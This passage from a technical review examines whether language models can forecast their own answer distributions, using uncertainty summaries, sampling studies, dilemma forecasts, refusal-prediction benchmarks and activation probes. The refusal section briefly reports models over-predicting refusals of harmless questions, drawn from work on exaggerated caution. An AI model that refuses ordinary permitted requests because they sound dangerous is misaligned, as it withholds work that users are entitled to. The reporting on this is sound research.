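The model must also have been naming the wrong alternatives, because unanimous questions don't fully explain why the prompted summaries lost to the greedy answer. If they did, the summaries should have done best on SimpleQA, where the answers varied on more than four questions in five, but they lost by 4 points there and by only 2 on TriviaQA.

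### Where the summaries went wrong

Kirchhof and colleagues examined the reasoned summaries of Qwen2.5 72B more closely, on 500 questions from each set. They used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each summary named one answer or several and whether the samples agreed, allowing for one or two that differed from the rest. The percentages in this table are shares of all the questions.

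| | Summary names one answer | Summary names several |
|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 18% | 36% |
| Samples vary | 7% | 39% |

The samples agreed on 54% of the questions. On two thirds of those, or 36% of all questions, the summaries still named several answers. The greedy answer makes the opposite mistake because it names only one answer, so it leaves out real alternatives on all of the 46% of questions where the samples varied.

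By this count, the reasoned summary was wrong on 43% of the questions and the greedy answer on 46%, yet the greedy answer had the better SelfReflect score. The count only measures whether a summary names several answers, while the score also depends on whether they match the answers the model gives when sampled. For example, when asked for the founding date of Valdivia, a town in Colombia, the model gave ten different dates in ten samples, from 1616 to 1886. Its summary expressed uncertainty, but both dates it offered were in 1679, a year that appeared in none of the samples.

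Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the summaries express uncertainty almost independently of whether the samples vary. Overall there is a weak relationship: the summaries named several answers on 67% of the questions where the samples agreed and on 85% of those where they varied. But some of that difference comes from mixing easy and hard sets of questions. On SimpleQA, the hardest set, the summaries named several answers about nine times in ten whether or not the samples agreed. On TriviaQA, they did so on about 58% of questions where the samples agreed and 81% where they varied. A model that hedged more on questions that sound obscure could produce this pattern, although the TriviaQA figures are also consistent with the model having some information about its own answers.

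### Possible answers and the model's own answers

The prompt may partly explain the poor results. Its instruction was to "summarize all possible answers to this question", with no mention of the answers the model itself would give if asked repeatedly. Kirchhof and colleagues explain in a footnote that they mean the model's own answers, but the models were not shown the footnote. Many of the grammar prompts in the previous section had the same problem.

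Some of the summaries read like replies to the literal question. When Qwen2.5 72B was asked when the artist Tatsuo Miyajima had his first solo exhibition, all ten samples that the paper prints gave 1988. The summary described 1988 as the year "most commonly cited in reliable sources" and added that 1986 was possible but less well documented. These statements are about the evidence for each date and don't predict which answers the model would give.

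The summaries also did somewhat better at the task in the prompt. On Natural Questions, a model judge found the correct answer in 71.3% of Qwen2.5 72B's greedy answers, 72.2% of its prompted summaries and 74.1% of its reasoned summaries. The scores for matching the model's own answers moved the other way. Longer replies have more chances to include the right answer, so this isn't strong evidence that the model understood the request differently from the researchers. But a summary can become more useful to someone looking for the correct answer while describing the model's own answers less accurately.

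Training partly tests the objection, because examples can show a model what kind of summary the researchers want, however they word the prompt. Kirchhof and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, with reasoning turned off, on 10,000 summaries written from samples. After twenty passes through summaries for Natural Questions, its score improved from 93 to 87 on the training questions, but only from 94 to 93 on new questions from the same set. On TriviaQA, it worsened from 95 to 98. They conclude that the model memorized individual summaries rather than learning a general way to describe its own answers.

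Shorter training looked slightly better. After five passes, the score improved by 2 points on new Natural Questions items and worsened by 1 on new TriviaQA items, whichever set the training summaries came from. A change in style could explain this, since hedging more often would improve the score on Natural Questions, where answers vary more, and worsen it on TriviaQA.

The model still failed after training, which makes the wording of the prompt a less convincing explanation, but this result comes from one model with 8 billion parameters. Binder and colleagues had more success when they trained larger models to predict one letter or word of their responses. A full summary requires predicting much more, because many of the sampled answers are sentences, such as "Valdivia, Antioquia, Colombia, was founded on" followed by a date, which differ only after a dozen or more tokens. If a model can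 anticipate little beyond its first word, as the results of Binder and colleagues suggest, it would have trouble listing the dates in advance. The simplest further test would be to keep the questions and the scoring but ask the model which answers it would give in 50 attempts.

Without such a test, the abstract's claim that modern models are "incapable of revealing what they are uncertain about" is too strong. The experiments do show that users can't reliably predict these models' answers by asking what the possible answers are.

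### Distributions that a model can describe but not sample

GPT-4o can describe a distribution accurately even when its choices follow a very different one. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, researchers told it to choose A with a probability of 0.7 and B with a probability of 0.3, making one choice per reply. It chose A in all 200 replies. When they asked for the distribution in a single reply, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Across five tasks of this kind, including a fair coin, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 for GPT-4o's choices and 0.03 for its descriptions.

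The accurate descriptions are not evidence of self-knowledge, because the prompt stated the target and GPT-4o only had to repeat the numbers in another form. Its descriptions would have been very poor forecasts of its own choices. If the choices are 0.52 from the target on average and the descriptions are within 0.03 of it, the descriptions must be at least 0.52 − 0.03 = 0.49 from the choices on average.

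GPT-4o did respond to the stated probabilities, since its single choice moved from A to B when the researchers swapped them. It might also have been able to say that it would always pick the more likely option. The researchers didn't ask it to forecast its own choices, so the study doesn't show whether it could.

The gap still matters for tests of self-prediction. When a model's answers happen to match real-world frequencies, it can forecast them well just by describing the world, so a high score doesn't show how it made the forecast. Requests for random choices help distinguish knowledge of the world from knowledge of the model. GPT-4o said heads in 85% of 200 replies when asked to flip a coin, and 42 in 78% when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. A model that relied on general knowledge of coins and random numbers would forecast 50% and 1%.

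Even a correct forecast of 78% would need to be compared with an outsider's forecast, because the preference for 42 might be common knowledge. Differences between models would help here, since the researchers tested five other model families and found that their favourite numbers were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. If a model could name its own favourite and how often it gives that answer, and other models with the same information could not, that would be better evidence than a model's description of the possible founding dates of a town.

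The way models acquire these habits could also make self-prediction harder. OLMo 2, whose developers have released its intermediate versions, was 0.236 from the targets on average before any instruction training. The distance grew to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 over three successive stages of further training. For Qwen2.5 7B, the distance was 0.203 in the base model and 0.540 in the instruction-tuned version, but only 0.168 in a version that had continued training on large amounts of other text, mostly code. If a model learned early in training how often people choose each option, and later training changed the model's own choices, that knowledge would no longer describe the model's choices. Training the model on its own recent choices could correct this, as in the experiments of Binder and colleagues.

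### Training a model to list answers with probabilities

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to write several answers in one reply and give each a probability. Their training reward sets a different goal from forecasting what repeated sampling would produce, although their description of the method can sound like such a forecast. They say that a language model implicitly encodes a distribution over possible answers, and that they want it to write this distribution out.

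They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. Suppose that a reply contains K answers with stated probabilities q₁ to q_K, and let cᵢ be 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward is

R = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)².

The first sum counts the correct answers. The second part is a Brier score for the stated probabilities. The model keeps this score low by giving each answer the probability that the answer is correct. The formula does not include how often the model would have given that answer on its own.

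An accurate self-forecast can therefore earn a low reward. When asked for the capital of France, the model from the first section answers Lyon seven times in ten, Paris twice and Marseille once. If it writes Lyon 0.7, Paris 0.2 and Marseille 0.1, its forecast matches its own answers perfectly. Only Paris is correct, so the squared differences are 0.49, 0.64 and 0.01. Their mean is 0.38, which gives a reward of 0.62. If it instead writes Paris 0.9 and gives the other two 0.05 each, it describes its usual answers poorly but earns 0.995. The probabilities that best describe the model's answers also maximize its expected reward only where an answer that it gives 70% of the time is also right 70% of the time.

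An example in the paper fits this reading. Given a patient who is feverish, underweight and coughing blood, the model discusses the symptoms, then assigns a probability of 0.40 to tuberculosis and 0.30 each to pneumonia and bronchitis. Its reasoning never mentions how often it would give each diagnosis. The probabilities are also rather imprecise, since the model ranks bronchitis below pneumonia but gives them the same probability.

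Listing several answers in one reply takes fewer tokens than drawing them separately. Puri and colleagues compared this method with drawing three separate replies from a model they had trained to give one answer with a confidence figure. On a set of medical cases where several diagnoses can be right, the model that listed three diagnoses in one reply scored 0.77 for correct answers and used 510 tokens, while the three separate replies scored 0.65 and used 1,378. The list never repeated a diagnosis, whereas the separate replies often did. However, the first diagnosis on the list was right in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for a single reply from the other model.

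These lists are deliberately more varied than repeated samples. A model that tends to give the same diagnosis every time would repeat it in three separate replies, but it is trained to list three different ones. The list may therefore include diagnoses that the model would almost never give if asked for one. Puri and colleagues report that their training also improves calibration for sets of answers, but they measure calibration against whether the answers are correct, not how often the model gives them.

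A similar reward could train a model to forecast itself. Researchers would sample single answers from the model and replace cᵢ in the squared difference with the share of samples that gave answer i. They would also drop the bonus for correct answers, because it favours true answers over those the model is likely to give. The samples would have to come either from the model as it changes during training, as in Geiping's experiments, or from a fixed copy that the forecasts are meant to describe.

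## Forecasting a choice before reasoning about it

Binder and colleagues' results suggest that self-simulation can't help a model forecast an answer it reaches only after long written reasoning. *Me, Myself, and π*, a workshop paper from Carnegie Mellon University, nevertheless claims that a model can tell, before it starts reasoning, what answer it will reach. The evidence comes from a benchmark called Introspect-Bench, mainly from a task built on ethical dilemmas.

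### Three answers to one dilemma

Each dilemma offers two actions, A and B. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 750 of them, one for every combination of a moral conflict (such as loyalty against truth), a relationship, a setting and a complication. Three models then stated how likely they were to choose each action, and the researchers kept the 196 dilemmas on which the models disagreed strongly.

The researchers asked each model about a dilemma in three ways. For the reasoned answer, they asked it to work through the dilemma step by step and finish with a probability for each action, then averaged the probabilities over ten runs. For the forecast, they used a separate prompt that told the model it was about to reason through the dilemma but should not solve it yet, and asked what probabilities its future self would state. For the direct answer, they asked for the probabilities immediately,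 with no reasoning and no mention of a future self.

The target of the forecast is therefore an average of stated probabilities rather than a count of choices. A model that writes 0.7 for action A in all ten runs has an average of 0.7, and so does a model that writes 1 in seven runs and 0 in three. Even a perfect forecast of the average would not distinguish the two, so the task does not measure the spread of answers. The benchmark's general settings also put the temperature at 0 for most queries, and at that temperature ten runs would differ little.

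To compare the answers, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another. For two actions it is

KL(p ‖ q) = p(A) ln[p(A)/q(A)] + p(B) ln[p(B)/q(B)],

where p is the reasoned answer and q is the forecast or the direct answer. The divergence is 0 when the two are identical. Suppose that a model's reasoned answer gives A a probability of 0.8, its forecast gives A 0.7, and its direct answer gives A 0.5. The divergence is then about 0.03 for the forecast and 0.19 for the direct answer, so the forecast is much nearer.

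The researchers report that, on average, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT 5.2 diverged much less from its reasoned answers than its direct answers did. The reasoned answers came from five settings of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. The researchers argue that this "definitively shows" that models have latent access to their long-term behaviour.

### A forecast or a more careful answer

The forecasting prompt may only have made GPT 5.2 answer the dilemma more carefully. A person who is asked what they would decide after a week's thought may just think a little harder and report the result. If a week's thought usually leads to the same decision, their answer will be accurate even though they haven't predicted anything about themselves. Similarly, a prompt that mentions detailed reasoning may lead a model to consider more of the dilemma than it would if prompted only for two numbers.

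It's hard to tell how much the prompts differed in this respect, because *Me, Myself, and π* prints two versions of the direct prompt. One is only a request for the probabilities, while the other begins with an instruction to think carefully through the scenario. If the researchers used the second version, a general request for care can't explain the whole difference, although the mention of step-by-step reasoning still might.

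The forecast could also score better just by being less extreme, because the divergence heavily penalizes a confident probability on the wrong action. Suppose reasoning always ends with 0.9 on one of the two actions. The direct answer puts 0.98 on the same action in four dilemmas out of five, and 0.98 on the opposite action in the fifth. Its average divergence is 0.71. A forecast of 0.5 for every dilemma contains no information, but its average divergence is only 0.37. Comparing GPT 5.2's forecasts with a constant forecast, or with direct answers moved towards 0.5, would show how much of its improvement came from hedging.

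The researchers' analysis of the mechanism fits a more careful answer at least as well as it fits self-prediction. They studied Qwen3-32B, an open model, because this work requires access to activations. They converted the intermediate result at each layer into scores for A and B, which show how the model is leaning at that point. In their example, the forecasting and direct prompts led to different leanings at layer 60, near the end of the network. They then examined attention, the weighting that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the computation at the current one. At layer 60, the forecasting prompt consistently spread attention over more of the text across the dilemmas.

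In the researchers' example, giving the direct run the attention pattern from the forecasting run accounted for 23.9% of the shift between the two leanings. They suggest that broader attention produces "a more careful and broad analysis of the ethical dilemma", as written reasoning would. This is close to the rival explanation and does not require the model to represent its own future conclusion. The other 76.1% could involve such a representation, but the researchers did not identify one. The forecasting prompt is also longer than the direct one, which by itself gives attention more text to spread over.

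The experiment needs another prompt that asks the model to forecast what a different careful reasoner, such as an experienced ethicist, would conclude. This prompt would have the same length and mention of step-by-step reasoning, and change only whose conclusion the model predicts. If the ethicist forecast came as close to the model's own reasoned answer as the self-forecast did, the request for reasoning would explain the improvement. If the self-forecast came closer, the model would seem to be using some information about itself, though possibly only general knowledge of how AI models answer such questions.

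In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a test of introspection must distinguish a report about a model's states from an ordinary response to the task. The dilemma experiment doesn't do this, because a careful verdict on the dilemma and an accurate forecast of the model's choice can be the same pair of numbers.

A model may still have partly settled on an action before it writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an outside tool. A probe could predict the decision from the model's activations, sometimes before the first token of reasoning. Pushing the activations toward the opposite decision reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. Such an early leaning would let a model forecast its conclusion without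 simulating the reasoning. But the direct answer comes from the same network and should reflect the same leaning, so this doesn't explain why GPT 5.2's forecast was closer than its direct answer.

### Comparison with forecasts by other models

The Carnegie Mellon researchers also had models predict one another. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. A difference this large would arise about 2% of the time if self-prediction had no advantage (p = 0.021). This result pools the dilemmas with the benchmark's three other tasks, in which models predicted a word of their own response, identified the prompt behind a response, and guessed a secret word from clues.

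This is weaker evidence than the comparison in *Looking Inward*, where the outside model was trained on the target's behaviour. Here the other models had no such training, so they had little basis for a forecast except their own answers to the dilemma. Suppose every model simply answers the dilemma instead of forecasting the target's choice. Its answer will usually be closer to its own reasoned answer than another model's answer is, so self-prediction will appear to have an advantage even though no model has predicted anything. The researchers adjusted one version of their comparison for each model's general skill and each target's difficulty, but this would not remove the false advantage.

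The choice of dilemmas makes the problem worse. The researchers kept only those on which three judges disagreed, and in such cases one model's opinion is a poor guide to another's. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were also among the models tested.

The published scores allow a rough breakdown by task. They include ten rows for individual models and another labeled "Self Introspection", which the researchers do not define. The "Self Introspection" row is not the average of the other ten, so those ten probably show how well each model predicted several different models. If so, the advantage comes from only two of the four tasks.

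| Task | "Self Introspection" row | Average of the ten models' rows |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a word of the response | 54.6% | 52.3% |
| Forecasting the reasoned answer to a dilemma | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Identifying the prompt behind a response | 39.1% | 43.4% |
| Guessing a secret word from clues | 94.4% | 95.3% |

The gap is largest for the dilemmas, the only task that the researchers filtered for disagreement between judges.

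Karvonen and colleagues found that training an outside model on the target's behaviour can remove such a gap. Giving the outside model a written record of that behaviour may be enough. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own rates of behaviour on sets of evaluation questions, which is closer to forecasting an answer distribution than the dilemma task is. When the models saw only an abstract description of the evaluation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. The correlation rose to 0.19 when they could read a record of their past behaviour, and to 0.24 when they could read the exact questions. But Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outsider, reached 0.28. Models also predicted themselves no better from their own records than from another model's.

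### Predicting words and labels

In the word-prediction task, a model predicts, without written reasoning, the first, second or third word of its response to a creative-writing request. If the above reading of the scores is right, models predicted their own words only about two percentage points better than other models did, so most of the correct predictions came from openings that many models share. Unlike Binder and colleagues, the researchers don't compare the scores with the accuracy of guessing each model's most common word. They also give one score for all three positions, which hides any fall in accuracy after the first word.

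A separate experiment tests how a model might acquire this ability without being trained to predict itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 questions with arbitrary labels from a list of fifty, placed as either the first or second word of the response. They then gave it the same questions and asked it to predict its response, for example with "What will my first word likely be?" The training had included no such prediction questions, but the model had become better at naming the label it had learned to give.

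Qwen3-8B couldn't have guessed the labels from a question's difficulty or from general knowledge, because they were random. But it may only have learned to produce a particular label for each question, whatever else the prompt asked. The researchers also restricted its output to the fifty labels, so it had to answer with one of them. They could test for this by asking what a different model's first word would be. If Qwen3-8B gave the same label, it would be repeating its training rather than answering the question about itself.

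In a more demanding test, the model's report takes a different form from its behaviour. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 models to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had its own preferences, such as caring a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The researchers generated these preferences at random, so the models could not guess them by common sense. The models saw only examples of the right choices. In a separate conversation, they then had to state how much weight the character gave to each feature.

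Models of all sizes learned to choose well, but the weights stated by the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with the weights implied by their choices. Only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to give accurate reports. In a further run at this size, the correlation between reports and choices rose from about 0.25 early in training to 0.83 later, while the correlation between choices and assigned preferences rose only from 0.82 to 0.92. The model could therefore choose correctly long before it could describe how it chose. Qwen3-8B's success with labels does not suggest that it could report its tendencies in any other form.

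Atkinson and colleagues think the delay depends on where in the network training stores the preferences. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports were much more accurate than when they also trained the later layers. Preferences stored in late layers may affect the choice but come too late in the network for the steps that put them into words.

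### Difficulty, refusals and associations

Models did much worse on *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025), which tested whether they could predict more ordinary properties of their responses. Fifteen models took three tests, each comparing a model's prediction in one conversation with its actual behaviour in another. Ezra and colleagues put the score for guessing at 50% on all three.

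In the association test, a model listed five words it associated with a target word, then had to say in a new conversation which of a set of words it had listed. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, at 63%. The models answered "yes" far too often. Most of the words in the set had not been listed, so always answering "no" would have scored above 50%, which makes the results even weaker than they look.

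In the difficulty test, models ranked four exam questions, shown with their answers, from easiest to hardest for themselves. The true ranking put questions the model answered correctly before those it got wrong, then ordered each group by the number of tokens the model used. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order, and smaller ones about 60%. Models with written reasoning averaged 68.3%, and comparable models without it averaged 68.7%.

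The refusal test used about a thousand questions, some harmless and some on topics such as crime. Each model predicted whether it would answer a question, responded to it, and later judged whether its response had answered it. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted correctly only 32% of the time, well below chance. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting that they would refuse questions they went on to answer. One would expect this error from models that judge a question by how dangerous it sounds, because the questions come from work on exaggerated caution in language models.

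These scores understate how well a model could predict its answer distribution, because Ezra and colleagues compared each prediction with a single response. If a word appears in 60% of a model's lists, even a perfect forecaster will be wrong about it 40% of the time. Token counts also vary between runs. The benchmark therefore can't separate errors in predicting the distribution from the randomness of a single response, and it doesn't compare the model's predictions with those of an outside predictor.

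Newer models predict refusals much better on a different set of requests. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) compiled 300 requests ranging from safe to clearly harmful and added two paraphrases of each. The clearly harmful requests came from the AdvBench collection. The table shows how often four models correctly predicted whether they would refuse, both overall and for requests they refused in some wordings but not others.

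| Model | All requests | Refused in 20–40% of cases | Refused in 60–80% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

Each request had three wordings, and the model usually refused one or two of them for requests in the last two columns. Always predicting the more common outcome for these requests would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did about as well as this, Llama did no better, and the Claude models did somewhat better. The high overall scores come mostly from requests that a model always answers or always refuses, where there is no variation to forecast. Gondil did not test whether one model could predict another's refusals, and any outsider would find it easy to predict refusals of the clearly harmful requests.

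Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a question that it would probably get wrong, along with the correct answer. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they could answer. A small Llama model chose "What is the capital of France?", explained that it might say Berlin, and gave the right answer when asked. The task is hard because a model that can supply the correct answer will usually give it.

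## Reading the spread of answers from a model's activations

A model that predicts its own answers badly in words may still have the information it needs in its activations, as Cacioli's probe showed for correctness. Most attempts to read the spread of answers from activations build on the semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues.

### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues recorded a model's activations as it gave its greedy answer to a question, and calculated the semantic entropy from ten more answers sampled at temperature 1. The software sampled only from the more likely tokens at each step, so the entropies are probably a little lower than unrestricted sampling would give.

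They labeled each entropy as high or low by choosing the dividing line that minimized the total squared distance between the entropies and their group's average. If five questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.50 and 1.80, the line falls between 0.33 and 1.50, where the total is 0.12. Moving 0.33 into the high group would raise the total to 1.21.

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of high entropy:

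P(high | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations at one layer (4,096 numbers for Llama-2-7B), and training determines the weights w and the constant b. The training set for short answers contained 2,000 questions.

Kossen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Phi-3 Mini and two sizes of Llama-2 on four sets of questions. The AUROC for telling high entropy from low at the end of a short answer was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. It rose towards the later layers. The AUROC was only slightly lower at the last token of the question, before the model had generated anything.

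Kossen and colleagues also tested two models with 70 billion parameters on full-sentence answers. The probes again worked at both positions, but the best layers were more often in the middle of the network. They suggest that the last layers mostly serve to predict the next token, which in a full sentence often has little to do with the answer.

One of the highest scores came from the probe for Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where it did very well even in the early layers. Many of the questions are yes-or-no, and a model that answers only yes or no can't have an entropy above ln 2, or about 0.69. Kossen and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could score well on BioASQ just by recognizing yes-or-no questions.

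One test of whether the probes follow entropy in general put a passage containing the answer before each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had mostly been around 0.9, also fell, although its training had included no such passages. This drop rules out the possibility that the probe recognizes only the question's topic. But an outsider who saw the passage could have made the same adjustment, as with the rodeo article that raised P(IK). The test also used activations from the end of the answer.

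Kossen and colleagues tested transfer by training probes on one set of questions and measuring how well they detected wrong answers on the others, again mostly using activations from the end of the answer. Entropy probes beat probes trained on correctness by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC, depending on the model, whereas the two were within 0.03 of each other on questions like those in training. One explanation they offer is that entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world. Another is that correctness probes learn which subjects a model is good at in one dataset, which doesn't help with the next. The test doesn't measure how well entropy predictions made before the model answers transfer to new questions.

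### Predicting a distribution over meanings

In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict a distribution over the meanings of a model's answers. Unlike a label that only marks the spread as high or low, this distribution represents what the different answers are.

The researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 training questions at a temperature of 1. An embedding model converted each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings got similar lists, and the researchers compressed each list to 16 numbers. Their network takes the language model's activations from a single layer at the last token of the question. It outputs up to ten bell-shaped clusters in the 16-dimensional space, each with a weight, a centre and a width. Training adjusts the network so that these clusters make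 each question's 32 sampled answers as probable as possible.

The measure of spread is the Rényi entropy of order 2,

H₂ = −ln ∫ q(z)² dz,

where q(z) is the predicted density at point z. It is low when two independent draws are likely to land close together. For separate answers, the integral becomes a sum of squared shares. In the first section's example, with Paris at 0.7, Lyon at 0.2 and Marseille at 0.1, two draws match with a probability of 0.54, so H₂ is about 0.62.

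Phillips and colleagues tested seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on MMLU exam questions with the answer options removed. The table shows each method's AUROC for predicting wrong answers, averaged over the models.

| Method | Samples per new question | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Spread of the sampled embeddings | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
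| Predicted distribution | 0 | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0 | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Correctness probe | 0 | 0.771 | 0.679 |

On TriviaQA, the predicted distribution did as well as the spread of 32 sampled answers, but only because compressing each answer to 16 numbers had discarded much of its meaning. With 128 numbers per answer, the sampled spread scored 0.757, while the prediction stayed at about 0.70. Semantic entropy scored higher than both.

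Predicting errors is an indirect test of whether the network forecasts the spread. Phillips and colleagues tested this directly by correlating the predicted spread with the sampled spread across 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Averaged over 16 versions of the network, the rank correlation was 0.60 for Ministral 8B, 0.42 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.32 for Qwen3 4B. Some of the versions for Qwen3 4B had correlations close to zero.

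Llama 3.2 3B shows how far the two tests can differ. The predicted spread detected the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.666 for the sampled spread. A perfect forecast of the spread in those 32 samples would also have scored 0.666, so the network must have picked up something else that correlates with errors. Phillips and colleagues point out that the sampled spread is zero whenever all the samples agree, while the network can still rate some of those questions as riskier than others. This helps catch errors, but a network that had learned which questions are difficult could do the same.

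The predicted distribution captures the general kind of answer much better than the particular answer. It distinguished the model's real answer from a random answer to another question with an AUROC of at least 0.89 for every model. This test is fairly easy because the random answer may be a city when the question asks for a year. When used to choose between the four original options of each MMLU question, the predicted distribution selected the correct one 29% to 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The models themselves answered 36% to 55% of the questions correctly without seeing the options.

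### Predicting the spread of numbers

Probes' predictions have come much closer to the results of real sampling when the answer is a number. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave language models a series of numbers as text and studied their predictions of the next number. Most of the experiments used Llama-2-7B, which writes each digit as a separate token. After writing "123", it may still add another digit or a decimal point, so the size of the number is clear only once the model has finished writing it.

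Piskorz and colleagues drew 100 predictions for each series at a temperature of 1. They trained small networks on the activations of the last eight layers at the final token of the series. One part of each network predicted the order of magnitude (tens, hundreds or thousands) and was right more than 90% of the time. Another part predicted the value within that order of magnitude.

For series with values between −1 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.006 for both the mean and the median of the model's predictions. Using the series average as the forecast gave an error of 0.035, and using the last value gave 0.087. The greedy prediction was harder to recover, with an error of 0.015. Piskorz and colleagues suggest this is because the greedy prediction depends on the token-by-token path as well as on the distribution.

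To recover the spread, they trained a network to predict seven quantiles, which are values that a given share of the predictions falls below. For a quantile τ, a forecast q and a sampled prediction y, the training loss is

max(τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y)).

At τ = 0.95, the loss for a sample above the forecast q is nineteen times the loss for a sample the same distance below it. The average loss is therefore smallest when 95% of the samples fall below q.

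The resulting intervals were well calibrated to the model's own predictions. Across four sets of artificial series, the 50% intervals contained between 48% and 53% of the sampled predictions, and the 90% intervals contained about 91%. Errors on individual series could cancel out in these percentages, as they could in the averages within bands in *Looking Inward*. Piskorz and colleagues also found a strong correlation between the predicted and sampled widths of the middle half of the distribution. But they divided each width by the median, and a median near zero inflates both results, which by itself makes them correlate.

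The probe for the mean predicted the true next value of the series as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 sampled predictions. This is a weaker measure of how closely the probe matches the model, because much of the error comes from random noise in the series, which neither the probe nor the sampled average can predict.

The intervals became less reliable on unfamiliar data. Training on real series, such as passenger numbers and births, produced 90% intervals that contained 88.5% of the sampled predictions for new series from the same datasets and 82.1% for series from other datasets. Training only on artificial series produced 90% intervals that contained 67.7% of the sampled predictions for real series.

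### What a successful probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information for a simple predictor to estimate the spread of answers. In a sense, that information had to be there, because the prompt, the network's weights and the decoding settings together fix the answer distribution, and a predictor with a copy of the network could in principle compute it from the question alone. The success of a linear classifier is notable because it can do very little computing of its own. This argument is weaker for the predictor networks that Phillips and colleagues and Piskorz and colleagues trained, which may compute part of the estimate themselves.

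A probe can fail even when the activations contain the information. Piskorz and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the same activations, without the separate step for the order of magnitude. Their own design, which includes that step, had an error at least a third lower for the mean, the median and the greedy prediction.

The larger uncertainty is what a successful probe detects. Activations at the end of a question also represent its topic, its form and how familiar its names are, and all of these go along with how widely the answers vary. The numerical probes have the same problem, because a person can see that a series jumps around and guess that the predictions will too. Three controls would help to narrow this down:

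| Control | What a good score for the control would suggest |
|---|---|
| A classifier trained on only the question's text | The probe may be using visible features, such as topic or difficulty |
| A probe on another model's activations for the same question | The information is not specific to the model whose answers vary |
| A probe trained on shuffled labels | The procedure itself produces good scores |

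The first control is only as strong as the classifier. A count of the words in a question may miss difficulty that a capable reader would notice, so the second control is usually harder to beat. Shuffled labels show how much of the score is luck. With 4,096 weights and 2,000 training questions, a linear classifier can usually fit even random labels perfectly. Scoring it on new questions guards against this, but some of the score may still be luck if researchers report the best of many layers.

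Neither Kossen and colleagues nor Phillips and colleagues ran any of these three controls. Piskorz and colleagues compared their probes with simple rules based on the series, such as its average, which is a weak version of the first control. A network trained to predict the model's quantiles directly from the numbers in the series would be a much stronger version.

Studies that probe for other properties suggest that how much a probe appears to add depends on the control it is compared with. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a correctness probe was at most about 3 percentage points more accurate than the best predictor built from the prompt. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat a word-frequency classifier by 0.11 AUROC, but its 0.033 lead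 over an entropy-based predictor was well within the margin of error.

That second comparison also applies to semantic entropy probes. When answers are short, the first token often determines the answer, and the late layers are close to the next-token probabilities. A late-layer probe may therefore have learned roughly the entropy of the first token, which anyone who can see those probabilities could calculate without a probe. This would still be information about the model's own state, but the probe would add little to what the probabilities already provide.

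Researchers can also test correctness probes with question difficulty held constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same question, and a probe on activations from early in each answer still separated them with an AUROC of 0.740. Researchers can't do the same for dispersion, because all the answers to a prompt come from one distribution. They would instead have to compare models whose answers to the same question vary by different amounts.

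### A signal that changes the output

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe can read, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect. G. and Lindsey (2026) did this in *From Simulation to Enaction* with both the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B. Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

The researchers studied the entropy of the next-token distribution and the surprise of the latest input token. Surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token before it appeared. It is 0.69 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01.

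G. and Lindsey grouped activations by level of entropy and, separately, by level of surprise, then averaged each group. The averages formed an ordered curve for each quantity, so a probe could recover either. They then pushed the model's activations towards one of these averages while it processed a text, and measured the entropy of its next-token distribution.

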